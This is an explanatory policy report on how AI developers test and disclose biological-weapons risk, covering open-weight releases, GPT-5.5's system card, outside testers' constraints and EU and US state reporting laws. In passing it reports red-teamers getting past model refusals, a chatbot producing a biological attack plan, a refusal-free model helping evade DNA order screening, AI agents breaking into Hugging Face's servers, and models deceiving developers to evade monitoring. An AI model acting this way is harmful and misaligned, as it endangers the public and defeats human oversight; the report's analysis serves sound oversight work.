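OpenAI's second argument for releasing gpt-oss was that the model would add little to what people could already download. At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. On SecureBio's tests, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher on average than the DeepSeek model with web browsing. Two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI added them to the comparison and found that no open model was consistently the best.

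Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier. This estimate was cautious in one respect, because they had modified gpt-oss to make it more dangerous but had not done the same to competing models.

OpenAI was less cautious in comparing gpt-oss with closed models. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards. If those safeguards work at all, a real attacker would get less from o3, so an open model of similar ability would add more than the comparison suggests.

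Meta relied on a comparison with other open models when it assessed its Code World Model, an open model for programming. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model performed at or below the level of similar open models on biology and chemistry tests, so Meta thought that releasing it was unlikely to increase the risk of a catastrophe. The comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and OpenAI had justified releasing gpt-oss partly by pointing to earlier open models.

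Meta's model did not outperform the others, so its release probably did add little. But small increases add up when each new model is slightly better than the last. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous biology, and the best now scores 40. The first new release can score 43, the next 46, and after ten releases an attacker can download a model that scores 70, even though each release added only 3 points. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the seventh release, which would have scored 61.

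Supporters of the marginal argument can reply that a fixed limit is pointless once someone has broken it, because an attacker needs only one good model, as the BioTIER results for DeepSeek-V3.1 suggested. If a model that scores 70 is already available, withholding a second one protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of a useful model.

Open models also have benefits that a comparison of risks leaves out. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the companies argue that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging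 Face's staff used open models to investigate because the safeguards on closed ones blocked some of the work.

Dario Amodei, whose company did not sign, replied a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to hinder work on safeguards as to help it, according to CBS News. The signatories' case is also stronger for software than for biology, because defenders can often fix a flaw in a program within days of finding it, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

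A developer can use both a fixed limit and a comparison, as OpenAI did. It first concluded that gpt-oss was below its High threshold, then asked what the release would add to the risk from existing open models. The comparison alone could justify publishing a model above the limit as soon as one other company had done so. The first such release therefore matters most, and its developer could not defend it by comparison.

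That decision may come soon. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argued that other companies probably had, or would soon have, models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. By August 2026, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). Restrictions might slow the spread of new models but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. Guerra's team at RAND therefore recommends defences that do not depend on the model, such as screening DNA and RNA orders, detecting misuse early, and being able to respond to an attack and trace who was behind it.

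## 2025 and 2026: what developers publish and what outside testers may say

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model. To learn what a closed model can do, outsiders depend on the developer's system card and on the few testers the developer admits before release. The developer decides what goes into the card, and testers sometimes need its approval for what they publish.

### One system card, test by test

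OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and treated it as High for biological and chemical risk. In the system card, OpenAI describes seven tests of the model's abilities in this area. The table shows what OpenAI discloses about each one.

| Test | Comparison | GPT-5.5's score | Cut-off | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | Median expert: 22.1% | In a chart | None given | Better than the median expert |
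| Correcting published lab procedures (108 questions) | Experts' consensus: 54% | In a chart | None given | Worse than the consensus |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print (number of questions not given) | Experts' consensus: 80% | In a chart | None given | Worse than the consensus |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures (156 questions) | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% | In a chart | 36.4% | None in the text |
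| General biochemistry (number of questions not given) | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 30.97% | 32.32% | A rise of 30 points | Modest improvement |
| Finding the one protein in five that works | GPT-5.4 Thinking: 3.46% | 0.4% | 50% | Minimal ability |
| Designing DNA sequences | A free design program | Beat the program 13.82% of the time | 80% of the time | Well below the cut-off |

OpenAI also explains how it made most of these tests. For the unpublished procedures, PhD scientists wrote down methods they had used and added realistic mistakes for the model to find.

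The card is less helpful on how OpenAI reached its decision. The company had already treated GPT-5.4 as High, so the question was whether GPT-5.5 had reached Critical, the next level. For hacking, OpenAI states that the model was below Critical and explains why. It describes its biology tests as indicators for both levels, but in the biology section it does not say which results would have meant Critical or why the model fell short of it.

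Some of the results are also hard to interpret. Of the four tests of laboratory knowledge, only the one on unpublished procedures has a stated cut-off, and OpenAI used it in 2025 to help justify releasing gpt-oss. But OpenAI states no conclusion about GPT-5.5's result, so readers have to compare the chart with the cut-off themselves. A stronger version of the model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 81.67% on practical knowledge, just above the experts' consensus, which no model in the gpt-oss comparison had exceeded. OpenAI reports this score in one sentence and does not discuss it.

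OpenAI decided in advance to investigate further if the general biochemistry score rose by 30 points from one model to the next. Like the comparisons between open models, this check could miss a series of smaller gains.

GPT-5.5's 0.4% on the protein task is odd, because picking one of the five proteins at random would succeed 20% of the time. OpenAI did not tell the model that only one of them worked, so it may have lost marks by naming several or none. If so, the score may reflect the model's approach to the task more than its knowledge.

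OpenAI describes the safeguards only briefly. Persistent expert red-teamers could get past the model's own refusals, but a classifier caught the serious cases, and the final system blocked every serious jailbreak OpenAI had confirmed. OpenAI does not say how many experts took part, how long they spent or how many jailbreaks they found. Anthropic had published such figures for its ASL-3 classifiers a year earlier.

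### A checklist for system cards

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover:

- the threat that a test relates to
- how the testers built and graded it
- how they tried to get the best performance out of the model
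- the model's scores
- the scores of human experts, or another comparison
- how the developer interpreted the results

STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not uplift trials or red-teaming. It rates only the reporting, so a developer could do well by describing a poor test very clearly.

Under the last group of criteria, developers would disclose information they have often kept private, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. If Anthropic had followed these criteria in February 2025, it would have had to discuss the late alarm and the extra days of testing in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card.

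In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write the standard, and they sent their ratings to the companies for comment before publishing. At least one card partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, but the developers' reporting on any single test was much worse. Anthropic at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's reporting ranged from 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test to 8 of 22 on another.

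Two of their examples show how an omission can mislead a reader. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its card showed that the model had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

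The other example is OpenAI's use of that same test, in which it asked its models to choose a single correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later gave both models the harder version, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models, but OpenAI did not warn readers about this in its card.

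All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria. None included an example question, gave full details of how the testers had prompted the model, or explained what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic came closest on the last point because it published cut-offs for individual tests, but it did not explain how it would combine the results. These were among the most detailed cards of their time, so the average card was probably worse.

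Model cards from different companies remain hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, looked at the models that four companies released around the start of September 2026. They note that companies often test different things, and that two companies reporting the same benchmark may have used different versions, tools or settings.

### Whether the developer kept its policy

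Even with all of a model's test scores, a reader needs a clear policy to compare them with. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unreasonable standard can't fully explain the low scores.

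Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision. This vagueness makes the policies almost impossible to break. It also leaves regulators with less to enforce, now that laws in the European Union and California refer to these frameworks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might otherwise check whether staff had followed the policy.

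These ratings cover what companies wrote down. In practice, a company might be more or less careful than its framework requires, and an outsider would have trouble finding out which.

### Late and missing cards

Some developers publish model cards late or not at all. In 2025, xAI published its Grok 4 card six weeks late. When Reed and colleagues were choosing cards to study, they found that some companies had published none for their flagship models or had written too little about biology for a useful comparison.

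Missing results are much more common in China. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that nine leading Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Only 31 had a published safety result for that particular model, and only nine had one by launch. SemiAnalysis counted any specific safety result, including tests for toxic language and privacy, so even fewer models may have had published tests for weapons risks. It found no major Chinese developer that had released a leading text model with published tests covering biology, hacking and loss of control.

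The companies may have run tests they did not publish. SemiAnalysis points out that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. The Indian Express notes that the firm gave no comparable figures for American developers.

McCaslin and colleagues consider detailed reporting especially important when a model has open weights, as many Chinese models do.

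### What outside testers get

Outside testers can check a developer's claims only as far as the developer lets them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can ask the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine the model fully and retrain it.

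Most testers get black-box access and little technical information, and they have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with so little time may miss a dangerous ability, or may overestimate one because they can't repeat a surprising result.

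Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. A tester could leak trade secrets or a way past the safeguards, and staff have to supervise the work just before a launch. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, document rooms and a dedicated contact person.

Developers can restrict what outside testers publish. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on long software tasks. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR had accepted the same condition for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model.

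METR discloses this condition at the top of both posts. After its GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato also listed what it had removed: some detail about a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said none of the cuts affected the conclusions or the tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public post not meant as formal oversight.

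METR's openness lets readers judge the arrangement, but they still have to trust METR that the cuts were harmless, and they might not hear about a report that a company refused to approve. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but another remains because a tester that embarrasses a company may not be invited back.

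### SecureBio and GPT-5.5

SecureBio tested two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the later version refused no questions and scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and every human expert who had taken the test.

The score shows expert-level knowledge, but the lack of refusals is less alarming than it sounds because SecureBio designed the test around methods with both good and bad uses and left out openly dangerous material. The same version refused longer tasks with biological design software so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about its ability to do them.

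In some of these refusals, the model declined a request and suggested a safer alternative, but then went on to do part of what was originally asked. Three SecureBio scientists also spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions. They found that the models usually gave general guidance rather than practical instructions, which would limit their value to a beginner, but that an expert could still use them to plan research and find the difficult steps. SecureBio did not systematically test whether jailbreaks would work.

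OpenAI's system card included SecureBio's warning that the models' potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration," but its summary differs from SecureBio's own report in two places. OpenAI wrote that the tested versions had "stronger guardrails" than its previous leading model, while SecureBio called their behaviour consistent with GPT-5.4's. OpenAI also left out SecureBio's remark that different wording could weaken the refusals. These differences may not have been deliberate, since SecureBio may have revised its text after OpenAI summarised it. Readers could notice the differences only because SecureBio published its own report.

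OpenAI then released GPT-5.5 with its biological safeguards switched on. The released model differed slightly from the versions SecureBio had tested, and SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. The later pre-release version scored 53.2% on SecureBio's test of very rare biological knowledge, but a comparison in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. Either the final model was better or SecureBio had changed how it ran the test.

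OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group in June 2026. SecureBio received both the version meant for release and one trained not to refuse. One test measured whether a model could get dangerous DNA orders past screening software. The release version refused outright, so SecureBio needed the other version to measure this ability. That version scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested, though it used a known method that would be inconvenient in practice.

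SecureBio says it kept control of its methods for this assessment and that OpenAI only suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model. Its summary does not discuss who controlled the published text.

### A tester who thought the safeguards were too weak

In the summer of 2025, David Relman, who had served on the biosecurity board that reviewed the bird flu papers, tested an unreleased chatbot for an AI company. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave him a detailed plan for a biological attack, including ideas he had not asked for. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient. His confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

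Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations with chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies replied that they were constantly improving their systems and that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in some of the conversations to be public and harmless, and that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions.

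The New York Times showed the conversations to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Some thought parts of the conversations could help a skilled biologist plan an attack. This doesn't directly contradict the companies, because an answer can be useless to a beginner and still save an expert time. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the industry to block a wider range of biology information and share it only with approved users.

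Outsiders cannot check Relman's case because they do not know which model he tested. They cannot look up its system card to see whether the company mentioned his findings or explained why it thought the new safeguards were enough. The company also never has to answer him in public. The agreement may protect real secrets, but it also covers his opinion of the final safeguards, which would tell an attacker very little if stated in general terms.

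### How much detail to publish

The main argument for withholding details is the information hazard, since test questions and model answers can contain the dangerous knowledge the developer is trying to keep from spreading. A full description of how testers drew out a model's best performance could also help an attacker do the same. Publishing the questions spoils the test too, because later models may learn the answers in training.

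Publication lets outsiders check whether the evidence supports the decision. McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need this evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough, and that other researchers can use it to improve their own tests. They also point to companies in other industries that hid or distorted safety evidence. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

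It is hard to see how an attacker could use much of what STREAM asks for, such as the number of questions in a test, the experts' average score or the number of days staff had to review the results. The risk of publishing cut-offs is less clear, since Anthropic has treated some of its own as too sensitive to publish. Developers currently leave out far more than the information hazard justifies, and a developer that cites the hazard should explain which omissions it covers.

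A developer can redact the dangerous details and publish the rest. Reed and colleagues suggest printing one example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4. This would show readers what kind of task the model faced, and publishing a single question would barely affect the test.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend a second method for material that would be unsafe to publish even with redactions. The developer gives the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement in the system card. Anthropic has tried something similar by having SecureBio review one of its Risk Reports. The method works only if the reviewer is free to report that the evidence is weak, because a favourable statement means much less when the developer can veto unfavourable ones.

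Developers can also share information with one another, as they do with SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. TakeOverBench tracks models' scores on this test on its page *Biological weapons development*. It chose the test because companies share it, and calls it closer to an agreed standard than the alternatives. But scores are comparable only if testers run the same version in the same way, and OpenAI and SecureBio did not do this with o3.

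Sharing a test also discloses much less than sharing a finding. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned to share findings. Such exchanges would be private by design, so outsiders cannot tell from system cards how often they happen.

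## 2023 to 2026: from voluntary notice to legal duties to report

The government usually receives a system card at the same time as the public, when the model is already available. From 2023 to January 2025, the United States required some developers to report their test results directly to federal officials. The European Union and three US states have since introduced reporting rules. These mostly require a report when a company releases a model or after someone gets hurt, so a bad test result alone usually doesn't have to be reported.

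### The 2023 order and the government testers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came three months after the voluntary promises at the White House. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order applied to companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 1,000 times lower.

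These companies had to send the federal government the results of their red-team tests. The order singled out tests of whether a model made it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain biological weapons. A company had to report such a result even if it had no plans to release the model and no one had been harmed. But officials could not use the order to stop a release. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule for regular reports.

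Federal officials still learn about some models through voluntary testing. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a US government institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The UK AI Security Institute has similar arrangements with developers. Both institutes test whether models can help with biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking, and both have tried to get past developers' safeguards.

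The institutes often work in the last days before a launch, as the British one did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They can draw on classified information about likely attackers, which a company's own testers lack. But neither institute can stop a release, and a developer that disagrees with their findings can refuse them access to its next model.

### What the European and state laws require

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act states these duties broadly, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns them into specific steps. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. artificialintelligenceact.eu's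 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act.

Companies that sign the code must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and may release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. They still set the criteria themselves, as they did under the Seoul commitments of 2024. But they must now show their reasoning to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must send the office a model report on its risk assessment and safeguards before putting a model on the market.

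California passed the first of the state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), in 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as rewritten by *S. 8828*, takes most of its definitions from SB 53. So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. All three laws apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and place most duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

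| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Report at release | Model report to the AI Office | Public summary of risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
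| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What the company may redact | Very little in the AI Office's copy; more in anything it publishes | Trade secrets and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | As in California | As in California, but auditors see the unredacted documents |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |
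| Power to forbid a release | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No | No | No |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A large developer might treat $1 million as a minor cost of launching on time, though a public lawsuit by the attorney general could hurt it more than the fine. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents in all three states, but the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers that fail to report.

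The state laws require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds and how they respond when a model reaches one. A developer that substantially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to promises that companies once made voluntarily, although each company still decides what to promise.

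At release, the company must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Because the states require only summaries, a company could probably comply by writing that it had added safeguards and could not rule out that the model would significantly help with biological weapons. It would not have to publish the scores, cut-offs or sample sizes that McCaslin and colleagues wanted in system cards. But if the trial had found uplift, the company could not legally claim that it had found none, because all three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

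A company that redacts something must keep the full version for five years and, as far as safety allows, describe what kind of information it left out and why. Companies must therefore give some explanation of which omissions an information hazard justifies. But California's regulators do not automatically receive the full version, so they may have no more information than an ordinary reader.

California also limited how far companies can argue that a model adds nothing new. SB 53 does not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, unless the other source is a general AI model. A company therefore can't use this exception by pointing to a rival's chatbot. OpenAI and Meta had used comparisons with rival models to defend releasing open weights.

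### Audits and the missing power to stop a release

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor the unredacted documents, then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

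These auditors will check whether a company followed its framework and the law's other transparency requirements. They won't decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Because the audit is annual, a model may have been available for months before anyone examines the decision to release it. The audits could still help considerably, because an auditor with full access could check whether a redaction hid something important.

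New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes with lawmakers. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amended version she signed on 27 March 2026 does not include that ban.

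New York and Illinois will both require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* puts the penalty for operating without one at $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do, so a state could not use this requirement to stop a properly registered company from releasing a dangerous model.

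### Is a bad test result an incident?

All three state laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident", which they define in almost identical words. The term covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- a company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
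- a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A trial showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon fits none of these, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. On the law's plain wording, a company that discovers strong uplift has discovered a risk, and it must report an incident only if that risk later causes harm.

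This fits poorly with the California Legislature's reason for wanting the reports, given in its findings, which was to help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and may threaten the public. A capability may exist for months before it injures someone. A broader definition might have led companies to test less, as Kolt and colleagues had warned, but the legislature could have countered that by requiring tests as well as reports.

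The definition of an incident leaves two other gaps. SB 53 does not require a company to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights if the thieves have not yet hurt anyone, or an attack that a chatbot helped to plan if police stop it. The company must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event meets that definition. Other laws or good sense might still lead the company to call the police.

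The laws are also unclear about smaller attacks. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If someone uses a model to make a weapon that injures five people, a company could argue that no catastrophic risk has materialized, and a regulator could respond that the weapon might have injured hundreds.

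Europe's definition of a serious incident is broader because it includes a single death and serious harm to one person's health. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which a company must report within five days. A company would therefore have to report a theft of model weights even if no one had used them yet. The Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. Despite the broader definition, a bad test result before release is not a serious incident in Europe either.

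Officials in the three states may still learn of a bad result another way. Large developers must send confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, normally every three months. There is a good case for including a trial on biological weapons, because an employee could misuse the model, but a company might leave it out on the grounds that it tested what outside users could do.

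### One finding under four sets of rules

Suppose a large company has signed the EU code and operates in all three states. On 1 March 2028, a planning trial shows that its new model gives novices strong help with biological weapons. The company adds safeguards, judges the remaining risk acceptable and launches as planned on 22 March. At 9 a.m. on 1 June, it learns that someone got past the safeguards and used the model's help in an attack that killed two people and seriously injured 60.

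| Rules | 1 March: the finding | 22 March: the launch | 1 June: the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No incident report, but the company must find the risk acceptable before it goes ahead | Model report to the AI Office | Report by 11 June |
| California | No immediate report | Public summary of the assessment and its result | Report by 16 June |
| New York | No immediate report | As in California | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 June |
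| Illinois | No immediate report | As in California, in machine-readable form | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 June |

For three weeks, the company can keep the finding to itself. It may choose to tell CAISI, and its own policy may commit it to notifying the government, as Anthropic's did in 2025. Otherwise, officials may first read about the model's ability on the day of its public release, which leaves them no time to warn DNA companies or health agencies beforehand.

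In June, the company has to report the same attack by three different deadlines. If the attacker is still at large and likely to strike again, all three states also require it to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The dates in the table are for a company that immediately recognises its model's role, which could take weeks in a real investigation. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it runs from when the company "discovers" the incident, which may leave more time to investigate before reporting.

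The company would still have to publish the report if it offered the model only to approved laboratories, because the state laws count their use as deployment. Lending the model to SecureBio mainly for evaluation would not count as deployment. If the company cancelled the launch and kept the model for its own staff, none of the states would require it to publish anything about the trial. The public might never learn that the model existed, and officials would depend on the confidential summaries.

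### Employees who want to report a finding

On 1 March, an employee could legally tell the authorities even though the company did not have to. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for disclosing information to California's attorney general or a federal authority, or to prevent such disclosures by contract. The protection applies even if no incident has occurred, as long as the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

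If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month on the investigation, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff could take their concerns directly to Dario Amodei, but a formal channel matters more in a company whose managers don't want to listen.

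The protection covers only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the trial results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. This part of SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Illinois adopted similar rules, but New York's amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

Outside testers such as David Relman are not employees, so SB 53 would not release them from a confidentiality agreement. A legislature could extend the law's employee protections to contractors who want to report to a regulator, without letting them publish dangerous details.

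### Enforcement and the first disputes

By December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly fined a company under any of these laws. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the Commission had gained the power to demand information, examine models or order recalls only on 2 August. California's law had applied for almost a year, but outsiders could not yet tell how many incidents companies had reported. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and its emergency office did not have to start publishing annual anonymised totals until January 2027.

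It is also hard to tell when a company has broken its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 sets fines for this but leaves it legally unclear what counts as a violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, as it read its framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. A similar dispute could easily arise over a biological threshold that depends on words such as "significant".

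Companies can reduce this legal risk by promising less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised the framework as weaker and lacking binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to a summary of their exchange by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

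Amodei has a point, because a company that faces fines for every missed commitment may stop publishing ambitious ones. But if a company's binding framework contains only what it would certainly do anyway, SB 53 does little more than make the company publish it. Regulators could avoid this by setting minimum commitments that companies must include in their frameworks. New York's new office may have some authority to do so, since it can write rules to carry out the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements.

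### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Industry groups want one national standard instead of different state laws. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued in December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). This objection is weaker against these laws, because they apply only to companies that train frontier models and place most duties on very large ones. The three states also share most of their definitions, so a company could prepare nearly the same report for each and file them all by the shortest deadline.

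Congress has not agreed to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

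The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require companies to report incidents to the federal government within 72 hours. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill covers four kinds of incident, three of which require no harm: unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, and deception by a model outside a test. The bill would therefore close SB 53's gap on stolen weights. But none of those three would require a company to report that a trial found strong biological uplift.

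As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft that limited this to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, told the December panel that even three years was too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI."

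Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which Politico published in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* (2026), the bill would have independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess frontier companies and their models. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of mass casualties from a biological weapon, the department would have to be told within 72 hours. The bill would come much closer than the state laws to making a dangerous finding reportable before anyone was hurt, but strong uplift in a trial might not have to be reported, because a trial could show it without showing that an attack was imminent.

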